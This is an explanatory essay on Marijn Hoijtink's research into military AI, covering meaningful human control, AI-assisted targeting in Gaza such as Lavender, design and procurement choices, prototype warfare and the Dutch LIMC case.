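# Marijn Hoijtink on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

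## Who is Marijn Hoijtink, and what is the dispute over human control of weapons?

Marijn Hoijtink is an International Relations scholar at the University of Antwerp who studies how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). With several co-authors, she argues that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack, is a weak safeguard once software finds the targets. The software also gives the approver more targets and less time for each, so approval can become a formality.

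Her work is part of a dispute among diplomats, lawyers and campaigners that began in about 2013. People across the range of opinion support the principle that humans must keep control of weapons, but they disagree about what a person must know and be able to do to count as being in control.

### Career and projects

Hoijtink received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2016 with a dissertation called *Securing the European Homeland: Profit, Risk, Authority*. She then worked at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and is now an associate professor at the University of Antwerp, according to her profile there. Most of her later work connects security to commerce, as the dissertation's title does.

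In Antwerp, Hoijtink leads PLATFORM WARS, a project on the technology companies whose software armies increasingly rely on. A platform is base software to which an army connects its sensors, databases and weapons, and on which other firms can build applications. In *Platforms on the Frontline*, Hoijtink and van der Kist (2025) give the example of Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, which brings data from many sensors into one interface. Anduril promises users that it will speed up their decisions. Hoijtink and van der Kist worry mostly about dependence, because once hardware and operations run on one supplier's software, an army may find it too expensive to leave.

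Her other large project is Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, which she runs with two colleagues at Utrecht University, the conflict scholar Lauren Gould and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey. Algorithmic warfare is their name for war in which algorithms advise on, or decide, how to read data and whom to target. They chose the word "realities" because the project studies systems that armies already use, whereas much earlier scholarship speculated about future machines. Gould and Hoijtink also have a grant for 2025 to 2029 to follow such technology from the people who build it to the civilians it harms, with Ukraine and Gaza as their cases. In the grant announcement, Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Gould challenged the common claim that AI spares civilians. An earlier project of Hoijtink's, Deadly Design, dealt with the engineers of autonomous weapons.

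### What she takes from science and technology studies

Hoijtink combines International Relations, the academic study of states, war and diplomacy, with science and technology studies (STS). STS examines how people make scientific knowledge and machines, and how those machines then change what people do. To understand a weapon, an STS researcher may interview its engineers, read the laboratory's archives and visit the trade fair where the manufacturer sells it, looking for choices that nobody thought of as political at the time.

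Researchers in the field often study people, organisations, rules and machines together as a sociotechnical system, because each shapes what the others do. Seen this way, an air-defence battery includes the crew and their training, the orders on when to fire, the layout of the screen, and the firm that updates the software. The answer to a question such as "who fired?" then includes more than the person at the console.

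In *Technology and Agency in International Relations* (2019), which they edited, Hoijtink and Leese brought this way of thinking to a discipline that they argued still under-studied technology. The book's central idea is agency, the capacity to act. Most scholars of international politics treat agency as something an actor has. A discussion of the book on a Utrecht University site explains that Hoijtink and Leese see it as a product of the interaction between people and technologies, so it can grow, shrink or move. In *How (not) to talk about technology*, Leese and Hoijtink open the volume with examples that include autonomous weapons.

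If an officer's capacity to decide depends partly on the equipment, then establishing that a human controls a weapon requires examining how the equipment affected the decision, not just whether a human was present.

### Which texts carry her view

Most of the relevant texts have more than one author. The clearest statement on human control is *Gaza war*, an April 2024 article in The Conversation that Hoijtink wrote with Gould and Linde Arentze, a doctoral researcher. They warn against treating the human in the loop as a failsafe and ask readers to look at "human-machine-human interactions", their term for the whole relation between the people who carry out an attack, the system they use and the people subjected to it. They published a longer Dutch version that year in the weeklies *De Groene Amsterdammer* and *Knack*. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze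 Drones* summarises that version in English.

She usually writes with others about the making of military AI, too. Hoijtink and Jaarsma (2025) urge lawyers to examine design as closely as use in *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them*. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld (2022) study Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow in *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military*, and state that they contributed equally.

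Two pieces are hers alone. Hoijtink (2022), in *‘Prototype warfare’*, describes how Western armies came to field unfinished technology early and learn from it in operations. She returned to the subject in a signed essay within a collection by seven scholars, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), in *Myth, Power, and Agency*. Neither piece is mainly about the officer who approves a target. The essay in that collection that does take up human control is by Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark. Bode's reasoning runs close to Hoijtink's and helps to explain it, but it is Bode's. (All seven did put their names to an abstract which states that decision-support algorithms challenge "the promise of meaningful human control".)

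Hoijtink almost certainly holds the view herself. In a Dutch radio interview, which Utrecht University summarises, she spoke of declining human control over life-and-death decisions and of people handing responsibility for civilian harm to the technology.

### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense adopted a definition of this kind in 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same one. The British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. Weapons then in service did not meet that definition, so it would have limited the discussion to future weapons.

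The American definition has the opposite drawback of being very broad. It covers air-defence systems that shoot down incoming rockets and, arguably, landmines. It works better as a minimum condition than as a test of which weapons should cause concern.

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. Its distinguishing technical feature, according to the Asser Institute's *AI-based targeting in Gaza* (2024), is that it processes and filters information and then presents it to a human.

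The Israeli Harpy NG is an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar, and it attacks when it detects a radar signal, with no operator stepping in. By contrast, some programs only suggest targets to a person. Israeli officers have said that a system called Lavender did this in Gaza, by combing through surveillance data, estimating how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and giving names to intelligence officers. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. A program of this kind doesn't launch anything itself. The officer can reject the name, and if the attack goes ahead, a separate weapon, perhaps an ordinary bomb, kills the person.

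Diplomatic talks have centred on weapons like the Harpy, but Hoijtink, Gould and Arentze direct most of their criticism at software that formally leaves a decision to a human.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. A human is in the loop if the attack needs that person's approval, and on the loop if the machine can proceed by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, the machine finds, tracks and attacks its target alone once it is running.

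In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini use a finer scale of five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column here adds the usual loop terms.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | In |
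| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which one to attack | In |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack | In |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort | On |
| 5 | Selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | Nothing further | Out |

Decision-support software that suggests targets belongs at level 2 or level 3, but it is not always clear which. An officer given a ranked list may actually be choosing among the targets, or may be approving them in order.

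### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread from 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In reports and policy papers, the group argued that international law should require such control over every individual attack. Some governments that disliked the idea of a ban took an interest in this requirement. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, they did so because the phrase is easy to understand, is vague enough for opposed parties to share, and lets negotiators stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. By 2018 the government experts meeting in Geneva agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. They could not agree on what made control meaningful, and Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than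 an empty box".

To fill it, they go back to the objections people raise against autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to answer each one. They arrive at three roles for the human.

As a fail-safe, the person must be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive damage. The underlying objection to autonomous weapons comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways that a human would notice at once. In tests, researchers have caused image-recognition software to misidentify a turtle as a rifle. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that future machines, which feel neither fear nor anger, might obey the law better than soldiers do. But a machine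 that did better on average could still make a disastrous mistake that a person would have caught, so a fail-safe would still be needed.

To fulfil its accountability role, human control must ensure that somebody can be held responsible and punished for an unlawful attack. International criminal law generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. If a weapon selects an unlawful target by itself, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each say, perhaps truthfully, that they neither intended nor foresaw it.

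The third role is that of moral agent, in which a human being, not a machine, decides to kill. The argument for this role rests on human dignity, since people whom a machine selects and attacks cannot appeal to the humanity they share with whoever is on the other side. This role is probably the most contested of the three, because the argument would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake.

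Amoroso and Tamburrini then distinguish two practical problems, and this distinction is the most useful part of their paper for understanding Hoijtink. The first is which powers the human keeps, such as the power to choose, approve or abort, which the five levels describe. The second is the quality of the human's involvement. For that, they ask for training against automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). They also ask that the system allow operators to access the information behind an output in a form people can understand, and to find out why it recommends a given target.

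They do not think that one level suits every weapon. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree among themselves on exceptions that allow less human control. Supervision at level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Approval at level 3 might be enough in places without civilians, or where humans have already picked the target during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Their rules are for weapons, but if they were extended to decision-support software, a program that selects people in a crowded city for an officer to approve would fall short of the default, however carefully the officer checked.

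### In the loop without control

Two hypothetical officers in different armies have the same authority. Neither army can strike until its officer approves, so both are in the loop, at level 3. The first officer receives one proposed target with the intercepted messages and images behind it, has a day to study them, and can send questions back. The second receives a name and a score, with dozens more in the queue, and cannot open the system that holds the underlying data. A superior expects an answer within a minute.

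The second officer cannot serve as a fail-safe, because nothing on the screen would reveal a mistake. Accountability is also doubtful, since the officer signed off on the strike but could honestly claim not to have known the facts that made it unlawful. A human has formally made the decision to kill, but has judged very little about the person who will die, so it is debatable whether this satisfies the demand for a moral agent.

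Bode argues in her essay that if the rules expect a person to ensure accountability, that person needs the authority, information and time to do it, and a real opportunity to deliberate. She takes this list from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues. Terms like "in the loop" cover only the authority. Bode adds that working with a machine influences the person's behaviour, so control does not run only from human to machine.

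Officers have always relied on files that other people prepared, so dependence on others' work cannot by itself be the problem. But an officer can ask a human analyst where a claim came from and how sure the analyst is, and analysts can write only so many files, which limits how many the officer receives. Software may remove both of these checks unless someone designs them back in. It is harder to say how much time or information would be enough, and neither Bode nor Amoroso and Tamburrini give a figure.

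Operators may also have meaningful control of a weapon without approving each attack. The crew of a level 4 rocket-defence system don't approve individual interceptions, but they may have all the control anyone could reasonably ask for, because the system fires only at incoming projectiles and they understand what it will do. The Dutch government went further and held that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, before they release the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for fixed targets known in advance but reject it for loitering munitions, because civilians may move into the area after launch, when no one would notice them.

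Hoijtink, Gould and Arentze do not use or define the phrase "meaningful human control" in their 2024 article. They object to the second officer's situation, which a ban on level 5 weapons would not change.

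## Why does Hoijtink think a human in the loop is not enough?

Israeli intelligence officers described their work in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 as something close to working through a long queue of names without seeing the data behind them. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink based their April 2024 article in The Conversation on that testimony. They argue that targeting software produces far more targets than analysts used to, so officers have less time to decide on each, and a respectable accuracy figure makes a brief look seem sufficient. As a result, they argue, approval becomes a formality, attacks speed up, and harm to civilians grows.

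More targets mean less time to review each one only if the army neither adds reviewers nor discards targets to keep pace. Somebody decides whether to do either, and that decision affects how much of the blame belongs to the software.

### The testimony and the denial

The officers spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. For +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in late 2023, reporters interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. For *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of generating targets with AI. The sources described three systems in total, and people often mix up the figures for them.

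| System | What it produces | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Buildings and other structures to attack | 100 targets in a day, against 50 a year at times in the past |
| Lavender | A score for each resident, estimating how likely that person is to belong to an armed group | Up to 37,000 people marked |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person enters a place, often the family home | No figure |

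Of the three tools, only Lavender is disputed. The army publicised Gospel itself in a November 2023 statement about producing targets "at a fast pace". Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the army uses a tool with the same function as Where's Daddy?, but did not confirm its technical details.

The best technical evidence on Lavender comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers supply data on people the army already suspects, and the algorithm looks for traits those people share, then searches for them in the rest of the population. Nobody has confirmed who in the rest of the population is a civilian, so the algorithm learns from the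 army's suspicions without any confirmed examples of civilians. Officers set the score above which a person counts as a potential target. Lowering that threshold produces more names and, usually, more mistakes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. They also said IDF directives require analysts to examine every target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

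Part of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The two accounts conflict on whether any software predicts membership, and the 2023 presentation counts against the IDF's denial. But the British defence think tank RUSI cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

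### More targets

The claim that the army went from 50 targets a year to 100 a day comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who was speaking on the record about the 2021 war. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink wrongly attribute it to intelligence officers. The claim also overstates the change, because it compares a quiet year with a day of war. By +972 Magazine's figures, the army attacked about 1,500 targets in eight days in 2012, or nearly 190 a day, seven years before it set up its AI targeting centre.

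In earlier wars the army could not sustain its attacks because it ran out of targets. Intelligence sources recalled that after three weeks in 2014 the air force had no targets of military value left. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, and did not run out. A senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that year that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. This evidence supports the argument better than the figure that Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink quote.

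Another good piece of their evidence is a book that the commander of Unit 8200 published under a pseudonym in 2021. He wrote that AI would resolve a "human bottleneck", by which he meant both finding and approving targets. He therefore saw human approval, the check that the human-in-the-loop principle relies on, as a delay.

### Twenty seconds and ninety per cent

The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer, whom Abraham calls B., describing his own habit. Utrecht University's summary of the Dutch version presents it as the time that intelligence officers in general have. According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. An estimate of civilian casualties followed, and then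 permission to bomb.

Common Dreams quotes B. as recalling that most of the mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". Listening for a male voice cannot catch that error, because they are male too. B. described the check quite accurately when he said that he had "zero added value as a human".

Confidence in Lavender rested on a manual check of several hundred of its targets in the first weeks of the war, which reportedly found it right 90% of the time. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the army approved extensive use after this result. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink argue that any figure that sounds reasonably high builds this kind of confidence, because it lets people delegate trust to the machine. L'Homme and Perez (2026) trace a similar effect back to the laser-guided bombs of the Gulf War, arguing that talk of precision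 has long made war look morally respectable.

The officers in Gaza knew about the errors. One of them explained that under the protocol you went ahead without being sure, because "you know that statistically it's fine". Their superiors had decided to accept the error rate, and training operators would not change that decision. This is a different problem from automation bias, where operators trust a system too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies of that bias in which users kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information.

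### What the numbers amount to

If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. This assumes that the sample was random and that its error rate held for the whole list. Even a random sample of 300 cases would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The error rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, and a stricter definition would raise it. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, an interview two years into the war, Abraham said that the targets could include members of Hamas's civilian apparatus.

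The sum also doesn't give a number of deaths, because the army still had to locate each marked person, estimate the civilian casualties and decide to strike. And 37,000 was the size of the list at its peak.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This assumes the officer looks at each name once, always at B.'s pace. Even if the true figure was several times higher, that is very little work for so many decisions about who may be killed.

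### The people at the other end

Debates about keeping a human in the loop usually concern an operator and a machine. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink use the term "human-machine-human interactions" to include the people under attack, whose behaviour supplies the data.

They give the example of displaced civilians. The traits that reportedly raised suspicion included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and changing address often. People whose homes have been bombed also move repeatedly and hand phones to relatives. By November 2023, about 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, according to the UN. The bombing could therefore make civilians resemble suspects, and a system that was 90% accurate in the first weeks might have become less accurate as the war went on.

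This is plausible but unproven. Human Rights Watch traces the phone and address traits to the Unit 8200 commander's book, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender, not to Lavender's actual specifications. B.'s remarks about phones do show that one part of the mechanism operated. An officer who knew that a whole district had fled could discount a change of address, but not if the officer saw only a name that had passed the threshold.

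The three also count harms short of death. They mention the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained at a checkpoint after facial recognition reportedly misidentified him as Hamas. They use the term "psychic imprisonment" for the wider condition in which people know that the army is watching them but not which behaviour will make them a target.

The phrase draws on an idea that Leese and Hoijtink brought to International Relations in 2019, that the capacity to act arises between people and technologies. Bode's essay in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues calls this "distributed agency" and applies it to decision-support software. The software lets people analyse quantities of data that would otherwise be nearly impossible to use. It also constrains them, because the data lack the context that people normally need to understand why somebody acted as they did. For example, Lavender's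 users, who could search a population of 2.3 million, could not ask a man why he had a new phone.

Hoijtink clearly does not want armies to move some of the blame from officers to machines on the grounds that machines share in the capacity to act, since she complained on Dutch radio that people shift responsibility for civilian harm onto the technology. Software can influence what an officer does without being responsible for it, and in the Dutch version Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink trace the harm back to the officers who used the systems and the companies that developed them.

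### Did the software cause the harm, or did the rules?

Critics can accept nearly all of this testimony and still disagree about who or what is to blame. Fortune (2024) objects that people decide whether to let machines choose targets and how much oversight to apply. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, goes further and argues that AI targeting helps excuse political choices about war.

The 2021 war supports this objection. Kochavi's machine was already producing 100 targets a day, and Unit 8200 has said it used its tool for finding militants in Gaza that year. Yet Israel attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days and, according to intelligence sources, ran short of valuable ones after ten days. By late 2023 the rules had changed. One security official recalled that a strike on a house that would probably kill five civilians used to require a senior commander inside, and even then was not always approved.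 Abraham's sources said that in the new war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. Israel was already bombing family homes in 2014, when strikes on homes killed 606 people, about a quarter of that war's civilian dead.

"Everything is intentional," one source told +972 Magazine. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home."

The best reply is that the rules and the software each increase the other's effect. Permission to bomb junior militants at home has limited effect if analysts can name only a few hundred of them. A list of 37,000 names lets the army use that permission far more often, but only if the rules don't protect most of the homes. Abraham takes roughly this view in the 2025 interview, blaming the combination of casualty limits, strikes on homes and AI-generated lists. He adds that the army could not have marked so many people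 without AI. Gould, speaking for herself, told Utrecht University that a faster kill chain is likely to increase civilian harm.

That reply is convincing, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the 2024 article. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink write there that such systems "inherently" reduce people's ability to check targets, and they do not discuss the casualty limits. The evidence from Gaza cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules, because both changed the campaign at once.

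The casualty rules also show a limit of human control as a remedy. Under the reported rules, an officer could have spent a whole day checking one name, correctly identified a junior militant, counted 15 relatives and neighbours in the building, and still approved the strike.

### Can people exercise control in advance?

Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon without anyone watching or approving at the moment of attack. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He says control in the policy loop is enough if the user understands the weapon and limits where, when and against what it can operate.

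Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites, or sends it out at night when farmers are indoors. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander took a risk but did not lose control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without controlling each fragment. He calls such weapons "will-extending" because they carry out a decision that a person has already made.

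Wood largely agrees with Hoijtink on her main example, although this looks like a direct challenge to her. He describes decision-support software as an archetypal "will-offloading" system, even when humans make every strike decision. The order of events matters to him because the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the attack before launch, whereas the user of decision support gets the machine's answer first and judges everything afterwards in light of it. An officer who simply defers to the machine has, in Wood's words, become one of the "meat-robots pressing buttons". He allows that good design and training can prevent this.

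He holds that somebody who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, only negligently. He does not extend this point to Gaza, but by the same standard the commanders who set Lavender's threshold and accepted its errors controlled the system, even if B. did not. Looking only at the person who approves each target would then miss the people who had the most control.

Advance limits are also much harder to apply to people than to tanks, because sensors can detect a heavy engine but not membership of an armed group. Wood's commander also picks an hour when bystanders are away. According to reports, the officers in Gaza usually struck at night, while the suspect's whole family was present, because they found it easier to locate people at home.

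### Would a slower review repair the loop?

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers more time. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggests that the tools could be useful if enough analysts checked each recommendation. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 100 officers only a little over nine working weeks, and the army's targeting division has hundreds of staff. An Israeli intelligence source quoted in a separate article in The Conversation nevertheless called human review of every target unfeasible. It was probably unfeasible at the pace that commanders wanted. A member of the targeting division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

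With more time, analysts would have caught some errors. An analyst with an hour and the intercepted calls might well notice that a phone had changed hands. But the analyst would need to see those calls, and Human Rights Watch notes that machine-learning systems of this kind do not show how they reached a result. The analyst would also need to be free to reject names without being punished for approving too few.

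Training has a similar limit. Bode criticises armed forces for treating the relationship between people and machines as a problem that awareness and better technology will solve. Researchers have known for decades that people are poor at monitoring a system that is usually right and lose skills they no longer practise. An officer who has never built a target file by hand has little to compare the machine's suggestion with. In *Algorithmic Dehumanization*, Hälterlein doubts that better accuracy or responsible use would prevent another Gaza, and calls for binding international rules instead.

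None of this proves that review must fail. The IDF says its directives already require an independent examination of every target, which is roughly the fix that critics propose. If the officers' testimony is accurate, the army told them in the first weeks of the war that they could skip this examination, even though the directives still required it.

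## Which decisions are made before an operator sees a target?

Before a name reached an officer like B. in Gaza, other people had chosen the data, decided which traits looked suspicious and set the score at which a person became a potential target. Hoijtink argues that such choices by engineers, companies and procurement offices determine much of what a weapon does, and that hardly anyone treats them as political.

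Hoijtink's case studies suggest that early choices narrow what an operator can decide, but that the people who build a system often have little say in what happens to it afterwards.

### From Deadly Design to the law

In her Deadly Design project, Hoijtink argued that the debate over autonomous weapons overlooks how engineers design them. She wrote in the project abstract, published by the University of Antwerp, that engineers largely define how these weapons operate and with what effect because no international rules restrict them. She proposed to use methods from science and technology studies to find out how engineers decide "who can be killed, when, and with what effects". This was a research plan, so her claim about engineers was a premise she still had to test.

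Hoijtink and Jaarsma made the argument to lawyers in 2025, asking them to examine the design process for military AI, the culture of the organisations that build it, and the role of private companies.

In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describe a growing consensus among governments, at least in principle, that states must consider international humanitarian law while a system is still being designed. They note that suppliers make choices about training data, thresholds, levels of autonomy and testing, all of which affect whether an army can use the product lawfully. Yet they found hardly any reference to the law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. A company's website is weak evidence of what its lawyers know, but it suggests what the company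 thinks its customers want to hear about.

### An imaginary tool

Suppose an army buys software that searches drone video for military trucks and draws a box around each one on an operator's screen. The tool and its numbers are invented for illustration, but some of its problems occurred in Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage automatically. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld collected accounts of these problems for their TensorFlow study, a version of which appears in van Hardeveld's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Google's expansion into security*.

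The supplier starts with data, in this case thousands of pictures of trucks. If most of them show a desert in summer, the tool will probably miss trucks under trees or snow, and the operator will not know what it missed. Maven's developers had not trained their algorithm on pictures of women in full-length black burqas, and they discovered this only when the military used it in Afghanistan. Some American drone footage also had position data printed across the image, which made the algorithm less reliable.

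Next, somebody has to **label** each vehicle in the training pictures as military or civilian. An army lorry is easy, but a pickup carrying four men with rifles might belong to a militia or to farmers guarding a herd, and whoever writes the labelling instructions has to pick one. The operator later sees a box marked "military vehicle" with no hint that anyone had to choose. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's warning that a weapon can hit its target precisely even if the people who identified the target were wrong.

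The tool then gives every vehicle a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a box appears. Say the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military.

| Threshold | Military trucks boxed (of 100) | Civilian vehicles boxed (of 9,900) | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| Medium | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Loose | 98 | 800 | 11% |

On the loose setting, the operator has to reject about eight boxes for every correct one. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that setting as 92% accurate, because the tool sorts 9,198 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. The strict setting leaves far less to check, but 30 military trucks never appear on the screen, so the operator can't correct those omissions. Four in ten boxes are still wrong because civilian vehicles are so much more common.

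The **interface** affects how likely the operator is to catch those errors. Designers decide whether the screen shows the score and the original video or just a box and a button. They may require a written reason for rejecting a target but only a click for approving one. One TensorFlow tutorial suggests that software should measure its own uncertainty and hand control to human experts when it reaches its limits. This is sensible, but an engineer still has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger the handover.

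Finally, the supplier sends **updates**. A retrained version may be better overall but worse at telling ambulances from army lorries. Operators who have learned the old version's mistakes will keep watching for those instead of the new ones unless somebody tells them what changed.

The operator makes none of these choices, but people other than engineers can make some of them. An army may set the threshold itself, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, and a procurement office can make access to the original video a condition of the contract.

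### When failure counts as learning

Procurement offices traditionally ask for evidence that a weapon works before they buy it in quantity. In *'Prototype warfare'*, Hoijtink studied an approach that reverses this order. She read American, British and Dutch policy documents, speeches and defence magazines, watched recordings from trade shows, and used material released under freedom of information laws.

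The term goes back to an American officer, Robert Leonhard, who argued in 1998 that technology would soon change too fast for mass production. He thought armies should field small numbers of early versions, each suited to a particular mission. The Pentagon has since made this easier. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, can award prototype contracts without following many of the usual acquisition rules.

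Hoijtink's main objection is that this approach treats a prototype's failure, ordinarily a reason to stop, as useful data and so as a reason for another trial. This makes the enterprise hard to criticise. She takes the idea from Michelle Murphy's work on development projects in Bangladesh in the 1970s, where a failed experiment only meant that a better one was needed. Hoijtink adds that Western armies shift the harm from failure onto the people who live where they run their trials.

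Her main case is the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a data centre run by the Dutch army. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its staff gathered online data about public opinion and protest movements in the Netherlands, including Black Lives Matter, without a legal basis. LIMC did not select anyone for attack. Hoijtink dates its founding to March 2020 in one place, but elsewhere dates the order that created it to 19 March 2021. The correct year is 2020. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023) dates the order to a week after the first lockdown measures, and the newspaper NRC Handelsblad had exposed the centre by November 2020.

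For that later study, Gould and colleagues analysed 1,600 pages of emails, minutes and orders that the government released after the newspaper requested them. Civilian and military lawyers separately warned that the legal basis for LIMC's work was extremely thin. Senior officers responded by asking the civilian lawyers to be more constructive. LIMC's staff could not lawfully process personal data, so they used Meltwater, a commercial marketing tool that summarises opinion on social media, to avoid opening individual posts themselves. They sent weekly reports on disinformation to the police and the national counterterrorism coordinator.

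In the summer of 2020, ministry officials realised that nobody had authorised these reports, and in August they told LIMC to stop sending them. The army still approved a permanent centre in October. After the newspaper published its story, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted the work but defended LIMC in parliament as an experiment. The ministry's own lawyers concluded in early 2021 that LIMC had broken the law.

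Bijleveld's defence is good evidence that officials use the word "experimental" to deflect criticism. The case fits less well with Hoijtink's claim that this way of working is largely immune to criticism, because lawyers, journalists and members of parliament got LIMC stopped. They had much less effect on the ambition behind it. An independent commission agreed in 2022 that the centre had acted unlawfully, but recommended more flexible laws to help the armed forces deal with threats short of war.

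Klaudia Klonowska, who wrote a dissertation on military experimentation with AI, raises a related worry in the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026): "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it."

### A reconnaissance project goes to war

Project SPEAR (Swarm-based Persistent Autonomous Reconnaissance), a Dutch effort to build a drone swarm, shows how much a system's purpose can change after its builders start work. According to DroneXL's *Dutch drone makers autonomous drone swarm* (2021), two drone makers, working with the research institute TNO and the software company Avalor AI, planned to let one soldier launch several drones that would gather intelligence together.

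Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink published a case study of the project as a book chapter in 2024. They traced how the Dutch defence ministry brought start-ups together with researchers and an army robotics unit, and what happened when the partners wanted different things. According to Utrecht University's summary of their findings, some of the start-ups were reluctant to see their technology in lethal weapons, and the ministry assured them that it had uses beyond direct combat and that full autonomy was never on the agenda. "I do not want the drones we deliver to be weaponized," one entrepreneur said in 2022. When asked how much control they had over that, the entrepreneur admitted to not being sure.

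Avalor AI later joined a trade delegation that the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, led to Ukraine. It returned with a contract to combine software from SPEAR with Ukrainian drones, which Utrecht University describes as a step towards greater autonomy and lethality. The company also stood to gain data from real combat. Its founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, had explained in 2022 that it could train its swarms only in simulations because it lacked such data.

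The ministry may not have misled anyone. Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, three years after the project started, and many people would consider helping Ukraine a good reason to change the project's purpose. The unnamed entrepreneur may not have worked for Avalor AI. Still, the case is evidence against the premise of Deadly Design. Software that divides a search area among several drones can probably do so whether they carry cameras or explosives, so the designers had not settled whom the swarm might harm, and a contract they had not foreseen did more to settle it.

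### Whose software is it?

Hoijtink's work on platforms is about suppliers that keep some control after the sale. She and Planqué-van Hardeveld studied the technical guides, tutorials and conference videos for TensorFlow, the free machine-learning software that Google released in 2015, and compared them with public documents about the American military.

Hoijtink and her co-author found that TensorFlow saves developers a lot of work by supplying labelled data and ready-trained models. One of Google's image-recognition models took thousands of hours of processor time to train. A military developer who starts from such a model also adopts choices that other people made for other purposes. Volunteers who improve the shared code may contribute to military systems without intending to.

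Project Maven shows why the military wanted such a platform. Its early algorithms were right only about half the time and had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. The team needed somewhere to retrain the algorithms as soldiers reported problems. Van Hardeveld and Hoijtink acknowledge that Google's exact role remains unclear. Its engineers may have built algorithms for drone video, or only helped the military use the software.

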